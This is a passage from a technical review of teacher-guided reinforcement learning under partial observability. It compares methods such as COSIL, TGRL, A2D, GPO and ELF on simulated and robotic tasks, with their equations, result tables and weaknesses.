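α = 0.01 + 0.49 × clip( (u − u₁₀)/(u₉₀ − u₁₀) ),

where "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1, and u₁₀ and u₉₀ are the 10th and 90th percentiles of u during the first 800 training steps. When the networks disagree strongly, α rises to 0.5. When they agree, it falls to 0.01. The coefficient multiplies the squared distance between the student's action and a prediction of the teacher's action from the student's own history.

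Haklidir tested this in a simulated motorway task, where the student sees noisy positions and speeds for its own car and its four nearest neighbours. At each step, each vehicle has some chance of disappearing from view. The results below are from the hardest setting, where this chance was 50%.

| Coefficient α | Average score | Worst of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Adaptive | 89.2 | 72.5 |
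| Fixed at 0.01 | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Falling steadily from 0.5 to 0.01 | 116.5 | 103.3 |

The adaptive coefficient fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, and the method lost most of the teacher's help. Haklidir calls the cause *observability blindness*. A hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros in the networks' inputs and in the observations they try to predict. The networks' predictions of what is visible soon agree, but this agreement gives no information about the hidden vehicles. Haklidir proposes training the networks to predict the full state, which is available during training, but has not tested this.

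The ranking is tentative because each method had only three runs, and scores with α fixed at 0.1 ranged from 74.7 to 131.1. The student without a teacher also saw only the current observation, while the others saw a short history, so its low score is not due only to the lack of a teacher. The adaptive method scored best when fewer vehicles disappeared, but those scores came from single runs. Its lead over a fixed α of 0.01 was also small, with 138.8 against 138.2 in the easiest setting and 126.6 against 121.7 in the middle one.

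The motorway task does not test the Tiger Door problem either. Vehicles disappear independently at each step, so there is no lasting hidden information for the student to uncover and no action, like pressing the button in Tiger Door, that would reveal it. Even so, a schedule that ignored the state did better than the adaptive rule in the hardest setting, and it needed no extra networks.

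## Weighting over the whole training run

A schedule fixes in advance how quickly the teacher's influence fades, so the developer has to guess how long the student will need help. COSIL and TGRL instead adjust the teacher's influence during training. Both subtract an imitation penalty from the reward, with one coefficient α for all states. COSIL sets α based on how closely the student follows the teacher, and TGRL sets it based on whether following the teacher leads to more reward.

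### A target for disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues' method, cross-observability soft imitation learning (COSIL), penalizes the student at each step by α times its disagreement with the teacher. The idea comes from soft actor-critic, which uses a bonus for entropy (randomness) instead of a penalty. A good coefficient for that bonus is hard to choose because it depends on the size of the rewards and changes as the agent learns. Users of soft actor-critic can therefore choose a target entropy, and the program finds the coefficient that achieves it. The target is fairly easy to interpret. For example, a target of log 2 means that the agent should choose between about two actions in an average state.

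COSIL does the same with disagreement. The developer chooses a target D̄, and after each batch of experience the program updates

α ← α + η( D_avg − D̄ ),

where D_avg is the average disagreement in the batch and η is a small step size. If the student strays further from the teacher than the target allows, the penalty grows. If it follows the teacher more closely than it needs to, the penalty shrinks.

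One clear advantage of the target over a fixed coefficient is that it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. In the simplified version of Poisoned Doors, the student's cross-entropy is −log(q/3), where q is its total probability of opening one of the three unlocked doors. The program finds the α needed to hold the cross-entropy at D̄, so q equals 3e^(−D̄) whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20.

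But the developer still has to know the right target D̄. A student that knows the code earns about 0.91 with a target of 4, and 0.32 with a target of 2. No student can get the cross-entropy below log 3, or about 1.10, so with any lower target α rises without limit and the student becomes the ideal imitator, earning −2/3. If the target is higher than the cross-entropy of a student that ignores the teacher, α falls to zero and the teacher has no influence.

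The right target also depends on the length of the task. In the dark grid with a light switch, the best student disagrees with the teacher once, when it turns on the lights, and then follows the teacher for 20 steps. In a grid that takes 200 steps to cross, it still disagrees only once. A target that is right for the small grid would let the student disagree nearly ten times in the large one. To set D̄ correctly, a developer would need to know how far the best student departs from the teacher, which training is partly meant to find out.

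### COSIL in simulation and on a real robot

Nguyen and colleagues compared COSIL with a version of ADVISOR on six simulated tasks, training each method from four random seeds. Both are *off-policy*, meaning that they can learn from stored experience collected by older policies. COSIL did considerably better in Car-Flag, finding the larger of two bumps, and Memory. The two methods were about equal in the moon landing and in two other manipulation tasks. The researchers argue that the three tasks where COSIL did better have larger optimality gaps.

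In one of the manipulation tasks, Block-Picking, two identical-looking blocks lie on a table and one is stuck to it. The teacher knows which block is loose, but the student sees only a depth image, so it has to pull on a block to find out. The trained COSIL student always tried the same block first and switched to the other if the first didn't move. Reinforcement learning alone failed completely, because random movements almost never pick up the right block.

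The simpler combinations did badly across the tasks. With a warm start, performance dropped suddenly when training switched to reinforcement learning, and a fixed mixture was often not much better than DAgger. The researchers had tuned these methods too, and tried nine values of the mixing weight.

Nguyen and colleagues then transferred the Block-Picking policies to a physical robot arm. Its gripper was strong enough to pull up a block that was supposed to be immovable, so they temporarily disabled some of the arm's movements whenever it tried that block. COSIL picked up the right block in 8 of 10 attempts and ADVISOR in 6 of 10, after both had managed 9 of 10 in simulation. This is weak evidence about which method is better. If both policies had a true success rate of 70%, their results would differ by two or more picks in about 46% of such experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also expect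 similar success rates with a larger sample.

#### Sensitivity to the target

The results above use the best D̄ for each task, from a search over eleven values between 0 and 1. In Car-Flag, the researchers also reported results for seven targets from 0.5 to 1.1, and COSIL was stable with about half of them. In the same task, adapting α worked better than fixing it at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and better than lowering it from 1 to 0 on a linear or exponential schedule.

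Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much worse COSIL does when the right target D̄ is not known, by running it with eight values of D̄ on each of four tasks. With the best value for each task, COSIL did about as well as their own method on three of the four. Its average performance over all eight values was much lower.

Tuning a coefficient directly can be just as difficult. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) compares several ways of trading performance against similarity to recorded demonstrations. One rewards the student for fooling a second network trained to distinguish the student's behaviour from the demonstrations. This method imitated the demonstrations most closely, but changing the coefficient on that reward did not effectively control the trade-off.

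### When copying the teacher is dangerous

Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of the two-bump task in which COSIL did worse than plain soft actor-critic, which has no teacher. In this version, stopping on the larger bump incurs a 100-point penalty unless the finger has already visited the smaller one, and the student's observation includes a flag that shows whether it has. The teacher still goes straight to the larger bump. ADVISOR failed to learn this task at all.

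The researchers think this happens because a very poor teacher leads the student to explore the wrong behaviour. COSIL's rule for α cannot correct this, because it does not depend on the reward. If the student starts to avoid the teacher's route and its disagreement rises above the target D̄, α increases and pushes the student back, whether the route loses 1 point or 100. Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising D̄, which might help by making COSIL more like ordinary reinforcement learning, but the developer would first have to find out that the teacher is doing harm.

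### Comparing the student with one that has no teacher

TGRL, or Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, makes that check during training. Besides the student, Shenfeld and colleagues train a second policy, π_R, on the reward alone, and they require the student to do at least as well. Let I(π) be the student's expected total disagreement with the teacher over an episode, discounted in the same way as the reward. The problem is then to

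maximise J(π) − α·I(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_R).

In TGRL, α is a constant. A second number, λ, determines how much of it takes effect. It is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which turns the constraint into a price for breaking it. With λ at least zero, the expression to maximise becomes

J(π) − α·I(π) + λ[ J(π) − J(π_R) ].

Collecting the terms in J(π) gives

(1+λ)[ J(π) − (α/(1+λ))·I(π) ] − λJ(π_R).

The last term does not depend on the student, and the factor 1+λ in front does not change which policy is best. The student therefore solves the usual problem with an effective penalty coefficient of α/(1+λ), which lies between 0 and α.

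The multiplier itself has to make the whole expression as small as possible. The derivative with respect to λ is J(π) − J(π_R), so a step of gradient descent is

λ ← λ − η[ J(π) − J(π_R) ],

where η is the step size and λ stops at zero. When the student earns more than the policy without a teacher, λ falls and the teacher gains influence. When the student earns less, λ rises and the teacher loses influence. (The pseudocode in the paper has a plus sign in this update, which would do the reverse. The derivation and the paper's own explanation both require the minus sign.)

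Shenfeld and colleagues set α to 3 and started λ at 9 in every task, so the effective coefficient began at 0.3, equivalent to a mixing weight w of 0.23. If λ fell to zero, w would rise to 0.75.

The Tiger Door maze shows how the adjustment works. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the trap −1, and going to the button adds 5 to the student's total disagreement. At a coefficient of 0.3, the trip adds 1.5 in penalties and 1 in reward, so the student skips it, guesses which way to go at the split and earns 0 on average. Once π_R has learned to use the button, it earns 1, and λ starts to rise. When λ passes 14, the trip adds less than 1 in penalties and the student begins to make it. The two policies then earn the same reward, so λ stops rising.

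The coefficient is now below 0.2 everywhere in the maze, because every state uses the same one. It is low even for the steps after the button, where the student has the same information as the teacher and could safely copy it.

#### What the constraint guarantees

Replacing a constraint with a multiplier can change the solution. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the two versions of their problem have the same optimal value if the rewards and the disagreement are bounded and π_R is at least slightly worse than the best policy. The need to bound the disagreement is one reason for capping the cross-entropy. The proof applies to exact solutions, but the program takes small gradient steps on neural networks. According to Song and colleagues, the theory of such hybrid methods remains largely unexplored.

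Even an exact solution is only as good as π_R. In Poisoned Doors with the teacher-weighted loss, a student that has learned the code earns 1 minus the effective coefficient. If π_R has not learned the code, it earns 0. With α at 3, λ then settles at 2, the effective coefficient is 1, and the student also earns 0. The student satisfies the constraint but gains nothing from the code. If π_R learns the code and earns 1, the constraint drives the coefficient towards zero and the student's return towards 1.

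If π_R eventually finds the best policy, the student can at best match it. The teacher can still speed up learning by leading both policies to useful experience sooner.

### Measuring the difference from stored experience

The update for λ requires the difference between two expected returns. Measuring it directly would require running many episodes with each policy, which would use a lot of experience just to set one number. Shenfeld and colleagues instead estimate it from the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience that both policies train on.

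Their starting point is a standard result about any two policies. If β is the policy that collected the data, then

J(β) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over episodes collected by β, and A_π is the advantage of each recorded action under π. The same holds for π_R, with its own advantage A_R. Subtracting one equation from the other removes J(β):

J(π) − J(π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( A_R(sₜ, aₜ) − A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

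For example, suppose the recorded episodes earned 0.5 on average, the student would earn 0.7, and π_R would earn 0.4. The advantages of the recorded actions then add up to −0.2 relative to the student and 0.1 relative to π_R. These sums differ by 0.3, which is the student's lead over π_R.

The equation is exact if the advantages are exact, but in practice a critic has to estimate them. The researchers found that training was most stable when the critics learned the values of the student's policy, so the estimates for π_R are rougher. They normalised the difference before updating λ, because its size varies between tasks and during training, so they could use the same step size throughout.

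The program has separate critics for the reward and for agreement with the teacher. It adds their outputs using the current coefficient λ, so changing λ does not require retraining either critic.

Each policy collects half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them. TGRL did worse in Light-Dark Ant when the two policies had separate buffers. The researchers attribute this to π_R learning little without the student's episodes, which makes the constraint too easy to meet. With a shared buffer, π_R also learns from the states that the teacher leads the student to, so the constraint becomes harder to meet.

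π_R is meant to represent a student without a teacher, but half of its data comes from a student with one. The comparison therefore measures whether the imitation penalty is still useful when the teacher has already improved the data.

### How well TGRL works

TGRL was the only method that did well on all four tasks, which were Tiger Door, Memory, a lava maze and Light-Dark Ant. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same settings for λ and α on every task, but tuned each rival method separately for each task. They also varied the starting value of λ in the lava maze and found no effect on final performance.

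The hardest test was to turn a pen to a given angle with a simulated robot hand. The teacher received the pen's position and velocity. The student received only the hand's joint positions and readings from touch sensors on the palm and fingers, so it had to move the fingers along the pen to determine the pen's orientation. An attempt succeeded if the pen came within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the goal. The researchers measured success over 1,000 random starting positions and goals.

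| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47% |
| Imitation alone | 54% |
| TGRL | 73% |
| Teacher | 78% |

TGRL closed most of the performance gap between imitation and the teacher. The coefficient started high and fell as the student improved, and the adaptive version ended up performing better than every fixed coefficient the researchers tried. This suggests that the best amount of imitation changes during training, and that even a thorough search for one fixed value would not have matched the adaptive version.

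TGRL can also overcome a flawed teacher. The table shows the student's success rate with teachers of different quality, averaged over ten seeds.

| Teacher's success rate | Student in Tiger Door | Student in the lava maze |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

The student that reached 65% in the lava maze did much better than its teacher, and reinforcement learning alone never solved the maze. In another version of the pen task, both teacher and student saw everything, but the teacher performed poorly. The student quickly matched the teacher, then kept improving until it was about as good as a student trained by reinforcement learning alone.

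TGRL learns slightly more slowly than pure imitation when the student has no need to depart from the teacher. This happened in three simulated walking tasks, where the student could not observe velocities but could work them out from past positions. TGRL still reached the same level as the teacher.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Shenfeld and colleagues describe two weaknesses. One is that imitation can be a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse. If the best policy is very different from the teacher's, the student may have to pass through many worse policies to reach it. In Tiger Door, a student that walks halfway to the button and turns back has only lost time. Lowering the coefficient removes the penalty for departing from the teacher but doesn't make the student explore, and the researchers suggest that such tasks may need an extra incentive to do so.

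The other weakness is that π_R may never learn the task. Its return is then so low that almost any student satisfies the constraint, and λ falls towards zero. This makes the teacher's influence strongest when there is no useful evidence that imitating it helps. The shared buffer makes this less likely but does not prevent it. The student that reached only 65% in the lava maze may be a mild case. Reinforcement learning alone makes no progress in that maze, and a teacher that usually fails provides few good episodes.

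By the same reasoning, TGRL should handle the two-bump task with a penalty of 100. Plain reinforcement learning outperforms imitation there, so π_R would come to score higher and λ would rise. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test that task.

Multipliers can also be unstable. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) warns that methods of this kind are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and can oscillate. In TGRL, λ keeps rising while the student is behind, even if the student is still responding to the last change. The coefficient may therefore be lower than necessary by the time the student catches up. The lava maze results suggest that the starting value is less of a concern for TGRL, but they come from a single task.

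### Doing without the second policy

Training π_R takes half of the episodes. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) uses a similar constraint for robots that should complete a task in the style of a demonstration, but avoids training a second policy. It first trains the policy on the task reward alone, records the average return once training has settled, and then adds the imitation reward. A multiplier shifts the balance back to the task whenever the return falls below a threshold based on that average, and the threshold is updated as training continues. However, the student gets no help from the demonstrations during the first phase, when a student with a sparse reward needs it most.

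Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compare the student with the teacher directly. They divide each training episode into blocks of 100 steps and randomly choose whether the student or the teacher acts in each block. The teacher's share of the blocks is a single number learned by policy gradient, which rises while the teacher's blocks get more reward than the student's and falls when they get less. The student also imitates the teacher during the teacher's blocks, so the amount of imitation falls along with the share.

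The comparison stops changing the share once the student is as good as the teacher, because neither gets more reward than the other. In 13 of 25 simulated control tasks, the share stayed above zero, which held the student at the teacher's level. To correct this, the researchers add a small penalty for each use of the teacher, so that a tie counts against the teacher. TGRL can also settle at a tie, but its student is tied with π_R, which can keep improving after it passes the teacher.

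With this overhead included, the method took 4.8 million steps to reach the same standard in the median control task, compared with 10.1 million for reinforcement learning alone. The method could even learn from a teacher that always failed. In a slippery version of Frozen Lake, the teacher planned a route that passed too close to the holes and never reached the goal. An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone never left the start. The student learned to follow the teacher's general route while avoiding the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes.

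Affinita and colleagues did not compare their method with TGRL, and they model the problem as an MDP, so it is unclear how well the method would handle hidden information. A teacher that knows where the goal is could keep getting more reward than the student, no matter how well the student learned to search.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher's influence should disappear at all. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) argue that once the guidance stops, a student with limited information forgets the safe behaviour it has copied. But their students have no memory of past observations, so many different situations look the same to them throughout training. This forgetting may be less of a risk for a student that can use its history.

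### A teacher the student cannot follow

An independent test of TGRL was less favourable. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, trained a four-legged robot with a teacher that saw the full state. When the student also saw the full state, TGRL learned faster than soft actor-critic, the method it is based on. When the student had only partial observations, TGRL did about as well as soft actor-critic without a teacher. ADVISOR also did no better than the reinforcement learning method it builds on. In both cases the student's behaviour remained far from the teacher's.

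The constraint is meant to ensure this, since a student that cannot benefit from the teacher should do no worse than one trained without it. But Li and colleagues object that this wastes a teacher that may have been expensive to train. They add that they know of no existing method that guarantees the teacher's supervision will help.

They also found that TGRL ran much more slowly than their own method. On the same graphics card, TGRL processed about 113 steps per second in the four-legged robot task, while their method processed about 119,000. TGRL needs fewer steps, and they stopped it after a million because it had converged. At these speeds, a million steps of TGRL take about two and a half hours, and the 30 million steps they allowed their own method take about four minutes. They attribute the difference to off-policy training, so the second policy probably explains little of it.

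Li and colleagues' main objection applies to any rule for setting the weight. If the student cannot imitate the teacher, lowering the weight on imitation prevents harm but leaves the teacher's knowledge unused. They therefore train the teacher together with the student and restrict the teacher to behaviour the student can copy.

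## Changing the teacher or the reward instead of the weight

A developer who trained the teacher in simulation can also retrain it until the student can copy it. If the teacher is fixed, the developer can change the student's reward, or drop imitation and use the hidden state in another way. All these methods need the true reward during training.

### Teachers the student can copy

Warrington and colleagues designed adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), which trains the teacher to maximise the return of the student that imitates it. The student acts, the teacher improves its advice, the student imitates the new advice, and the cycle repeats. The teacher's parameters follow the gradient

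E[ (μ(a|s)/π(a|h)) · Q(h,a) · ∇ log μ(a|s) ],

averaged over the student's own episodes. Q(h,a) is the return the student can expect after action a, given only its history, so the teacher learns what its advice is worth to someone who cannot see the hidden facts. In Frozen Lake, the teacher learns to walk around the lake even though it can see the weak ice. The student copies it and earns 4, the best possible return. In a version of Tiger Door with a reward of −2 per step, 20 for the goal and −100 for the trap, A2D reached the best possible return of 2, and imitating an ordinary teacher earned −54.

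Warrington and colleagues also tested A2D in a driving simulator, where a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. A teacher that knows whether the child is there slows down only when it is. The student's camera shows the child too late, so the student should always slow down. A2D learned to do this and avoided the collisions, though it took longer than plain imitation took to learn a worse policy.

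Nguyen and colleagues point out that A2D needs a teacher that training can modify, and that the student gets little help until this teacher is competent. COSIL can use a fixed teacher immediately. The proof that A2D finds the best student policy assumes exact updates, but the gradient used in practice is slightly biased.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* gives the teacher an imitation penalty. The teacher maximises

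E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α·KL( μ(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|hₜ) ) ) ],

so it avoids situations in which the student could not predict its actions. Simulating the student's camera at every step would be slow, so an extra network predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs. In one test, a quadrotor had to fly between pillars whose positions only the teacher knew. The teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the student succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 30% for COSIL and 8% for DAgger. In another, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera, and the success rates were 88%, 56% and 34%. Part of the gain comes from network layers that the teacher and student share. With those layers but no pressure on the teacher to be imitable, the student still reached 38% and 61%. The quadrotor teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, so most of that gap remained.

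The weakness of this objective is that it measures disagreement rather than the reward the student loses. In Tiger-Treasure, with α = 1 and a penalty of 1 for listening, a teacher that opens the right door at once gets a reward of 10 but loses log 2, or 0.69, for disagreement, because the student can only guess. A teacher that listens first gets 9 and loses nothing for disagreement once the student has learned to follow it. The objective therefore favours opening the door at once, by 9.31 to 9, even though the student then averages −45. A2D would favour listening, because it counts the student's reward.

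Mammadov restricts the teacher's inputs and leaves its reward unchanged. Two encoder networks, one for the teacher's observation and one for the student's, each turn an observation into a short list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. Under the paper's assumptions, the lists then keep only information that both observations contain. The teacher chooses its actions based on this shared information. Its reward never trains the encoders, so the teacher cannot learn to use them to pass along information hidden from the student.

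Mammadov tested the method in two simulated tasks. In TunnelVision, an agent crosses a grid of obstacles, and the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells while the student sees only the three in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a room, and the student has only a camera with a narrow view.

| Method | TunnelVision: teacher | TunnelVision: student | CollectHealth: teacher | CollectHealth: student |
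|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 100% | 19% | 100% | 47% |
| *Student-Informed Teacher Training* | 91% | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| Shared encoding | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The teacher now has to turn and look, as the student does. It also loses the advantage of its extra information, so a task that is hard to explore with the student's view is about as hard for this teacher. Because the encoders match observations from the same moment, a fact the student saw earlier and could remember counts as hidden unless the developer adds past views to the student's observation.

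### Guided Policy Optimization

Guided Policy Optimization (GPO), from Li and colleagues, trains the teacher by reinforcement learning but repeatedly moves its policy back towards the student's. The simplest version has four steps per round.

1. The teacher acts, and the algorithm records the episodes.
2. A reinforcement learning update changes the teacher so that it earns more reward.
3. The student trains to imitate the updated teacher.
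4. The algorithm resets the teacher to the student's policy, so that it again acts the same way in all states that look alike to the student.

Imitation needs the reset to find the best policy. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right, and the student cannot find out where it is. A student that imitates an informed teacher as closely as possible opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, whereas always opening the left door would earn 1.

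Under GPO, the teacher and student both start by choosing the left door 50% of the time. One update might raise the teacher's probability of going left to 55% when the prize is there, but lower it only to 47.5% when the prize is on the right, because less reward is at stake. The student learns the average, which is just over 51%. The teacher is then reset to that average in both cases, and the larger prize again changes its probability more. Over many rounds, the student's probability of going left rises to 100%. Without the reset, the teacher would end up always choosing correctly, and the student's average would return to 50%.

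Li and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the student's policy changes just as it would under direct reinforcement learning. This helps because the teacher, which has clean and complete information, does the difficult part of the learning, and the student only has to solve a prediction problem. The teacher also collects better data than the student would.

The practical versions replace the full reset with a limit on how far apart the two policies can be. Both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that restricts the size of each update. For a policy p, which can be the teacher's or the student's, PPO maximises

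R(p) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ],

where A is the advantage of the recorded action and ρ is the action's probability under p divided by its probability under the teacher that collected the data. With ε = 0.2, an action that did better than average gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

Let D be the average of KL( μ(·|s) ‖ π(·|h) ) over the recorded situations. In the version called GPO-penalty, the teacher and the student minimise

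L(μ) = −R(μ) + ζ·D

L(π) = D − ζ·R(π).

The program adjusts the coefficient ζ to keep the divergence D near a target d, multiplying ζ by a constant k when D is above kd and dividing it by k when D is below d/k. If the student falls behind, a larger ζ holds the teacher back and makes the student rely more on the reward. If the student keeps up, ζ approaches zero and the student learns almost entirely by imitation. The student's loss is still a weighted mixture, with w = 1/(1+ζ), but the teacher changes along with the weight.

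GPO-clip applies the limit to each action separately. The teacher stops raising the probability of a good action once it exceeds the student's by a fraction δ, and stops lowering the probability of a bad action once it falls below the student's by the same fraction. The divergence penalty applies only where the two probabilities differ by more than this fraction. If δ is 0.1 and the student takes an action half the time, the teacher can raise its own probability of that action to 55%, but no further until the student's probability rises.

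Every variant of GPO, including one that trained the student by imitation alone, found the best policy in both the two-door problem above and a version of Tiger-Treasure where opening the correct door earns 1 and listening reduces the reward by 0.1. In the version with listening, the best policy earns 0.9, while an ordinary imitator earns 0.5.

Li and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated robots, hiding the joint velocities and adding varying amounts of noise to the student's observations. GPO-clip generally did best, followed by GPO-penalty, then PPO with a critic that had access to the state, then GPO with imitation alone. A2D, ADVISOR and the other methods did worse. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. On 15 card and board games that test memory, GPO-clip again usually came first and GPO-penalty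 second.

Some of the improvement comes from the teacher's data rather than from imitating the teacher. On a simulated humanoid, a version of GPO with no imitation loss for the student still beat PPO with the informed critic. Imitation mattered more in a memory task, where a student trained only to imitate the restricted teacher did better than one trained only on the reward.

GPO can perform poorly if the developer sets the wrong limit on the divergence. A generous limit helped in easy memory games, where the student could remember what it needed. In two harder games, the student couldn't, and the teacher moved too far ahead for it to catch up. On one of them, Count Recall Hard, both versions of GPO did worse than ordinary PPO. The developer has to guess how much the student will be able to follow, much as a COSIL user has to guess the target D̄. GPO can also fail when the teacher learns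 too slowly, often because its extra information is inadequate.

### A fixed teacher and a shaped reward

Some teachers cannot be changed, such as a hand-written controller or a network that belongs to someone else. ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), from Walsman and colleagues, leaves such a teacher unchanged and trains two students. The *follower* imitates the teacher, and the *explorer* learns from the reward, with a bonus for reaching situations from which the follower would do well.

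The bonus uses *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. The developer chooses any function Φ of the situation, called the potential, and adds

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

to the reward for each step from history h to history h′. Over an episode of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

Σₜ γᵗ ( γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ) ) = γᵀΦ(h_T) − Φ(h₀).

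If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(h₀). The student does not control its starting situation, so the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. This is true even if Φ is a poor guess, though a poor guess can slow learning. If the final potential is not zero, the best policy can change. For example, if a pool of lava ended the episode with a potential of 5, the student would have a reason to step into it.

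ELF uses the follower's expected return as the potential. In Tiger-Treasure without discounting, the follower guesses, so its potential at the start is −45. After someone has listened, a follower that understands the sound can expect 10. With a penalty of c for listening, the explorer therefore receives

−c + 10 − (−45) = 55 − c

as soon as it listens, and nothing more for opening the right door, where the reward of 10 cancels the loss of potential. Guessing earns zero on average. Listening is thus better exactly when c is below 55, as it was before the shaping, but the explorer learns this from one action instead of two. In general, the average shaped reward for an action is the follower's advantage for that action. Even an explorer that looks only one step ahead can improve on the follower.

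An imitation penalty does not cancel in this way. In the earlier Tiger Door example, the penalties for going to the button exceeded the reward gained, and no later step offset them. With a potential of any scale, the trip would remain worthwhile, because by the end of the episode the student would recover whatever it lost by leaving the teacher's route.

ELF still leaves some exploration to the student. The follower would do no better starting halfway to the button than starting in the corridor, so the explorer gets no bonus until it presses the button. The explorer gets a bonus for listening only if the follower has learned to use the sound. The follower never listens by itself, so it needs practice in episodes where the explorer has listened first.

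Walsman and colleagues found that ELF beat several strong methods on grid mazes and on three-dimensional tasks in VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. Li and colleagues object that ELF uses the teacher indirectly and may require additional learning. In their robot tests, ELF, like some other methods with a separately trained teacher, did well on only two robots. The guarantee about the best policy does not mean that the student will find it quickly.

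### Using the hidden state without a teacher

An asymmetric critic needs the hidden state and the reward, but no teacher. The student's gradient is

E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|hₜ) ],

where only the critic's advantage estimate A uses the state. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* found that a critic with the full state produced much better robot policies than one with only the student's images. Such a critic is easier to train, and its estimates are less noisy. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* adds a further reason for using one: in its setting, the usual way of training a critic, which adjusts each estimate to match the next reward plus the next estimate, cannot learn the right values from the student's information alone. But a critic can score only what the student tries. In Li and colleagues' tests, the informed critic helped less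 in the memory games than with the robots. In Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, Warrington and colleagues' student with an informed critic did not learn a good policy in the time allowed. Their critic read the state without the history, so the bias described earlier may have contributed.

### Choosing between imitation and reinforcement learning

All these methods are more complicated than copying a teacher or training on the reward alone. Song and colleagues studied tasks in which the observations reveal nearly everything. They found that whether each of these two simpler methods is good enough depends largely on how random the hidden dynamics are.

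#### The perturbed Block MDP

Their theoretical model is the *perturbed Block MDP*. At each step, the observation identifies the hidden state with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, it can be anything, including an observation that normally indicates a different state. For example, a sensor that gives the wrong reading 1% of the time has δ = 0.01.

If the state changes predictably, the student's uncertainty soon disappears, because a clear reading now also settles where the system will be later. At step t, the decodability error is at most

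min( δ, (Cδ)^((t−1)/6) ),

where C is a constant. When δ is small enough, these errors add up to a small multiple of δ however long the task is. An ideal imitator with a full memory therefore loses little.

If the state changes randomly, old readings can become useless. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at every step, so the student has a new chance of error each time and a longer memory does not help. Song and colleagues proved that in such a task the difference between the teacher's and any student's behaviour can grow in proportion to δT over T steps, until it reaches its maximum.

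Reinforcement learning does not have to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so this result does not limit it in the same way. Its performance depends instead on how much the student loses by remembering only its last L observations. When δ is below 1/8, each extra observation remembered multiplies the bound on the resulting error in the student's beliefs by √(8δ), whether or not the dynamics are random. With δ = 0.01, two more observations reduce the bound by 92%, but computing time can grow exponentially with L.

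The proof about random dynamics concerns behaviour, but the loss of reward can be much smaller. Suppose there are two equally likely states, drawn afresh at each step, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time. The best student always follows the sensor, so it acts correctly 99% of the time. The ideal imitator follows it only 99% of the time, so it acts correctly in 98.02% of steps. Over 100 steps, the imitator makes about two mistakes, compared with about one for the best student.

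#### Tests on simulated walkers

Song and colleagues tested the prediction in simulation on a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The teachers used the full state, and the students used the last three camera images. With no added randomness, DAgger matched or beat every other method on all three. It also took less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the teacher's training. Behavioural cloning was competitive only on the walker.

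The researchers then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger, and at the higher noise levels it outperformed DAgger. Giving the student more images did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the reason is less certain. The researchers estimated how much a student's beliefs would change if it saw ten images instead of two to five. Extra images reduced this error only slightly, and the error was largest for the dog, the body on which reinforcement learning did best.

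In the dispute over compounding errors, Foster and colleagues had found that task length had little effect on behavioural cloning when the student could represent the teacher exactly. In a further experiment, Song and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 450 steps with students that saw only images, and found a strong effect on cloning and a weaker one on DAgger. They conclude that the student's inability to match the teacher may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

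#### The best performer can be the wrong teacher

Song and colleagues also found that the teacher with the highest return is not always the best one to copy. They trained teachers with five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and used DAgger to train students in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, even though that teacher's noise level matched the students' environment. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

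The likely reason is that noise makes a teacher act more similarly in similar states. If the student cannot tell two states apart, this does no harm as long as the teacher does the same thing in both. The relevant quantity is therefore how well the student can predict the action, and not how well it can identify the state. Song and colleagues define the *action-prediction error* as

E[ 1 − maxₐ πᴵᴸ(a|h) ],

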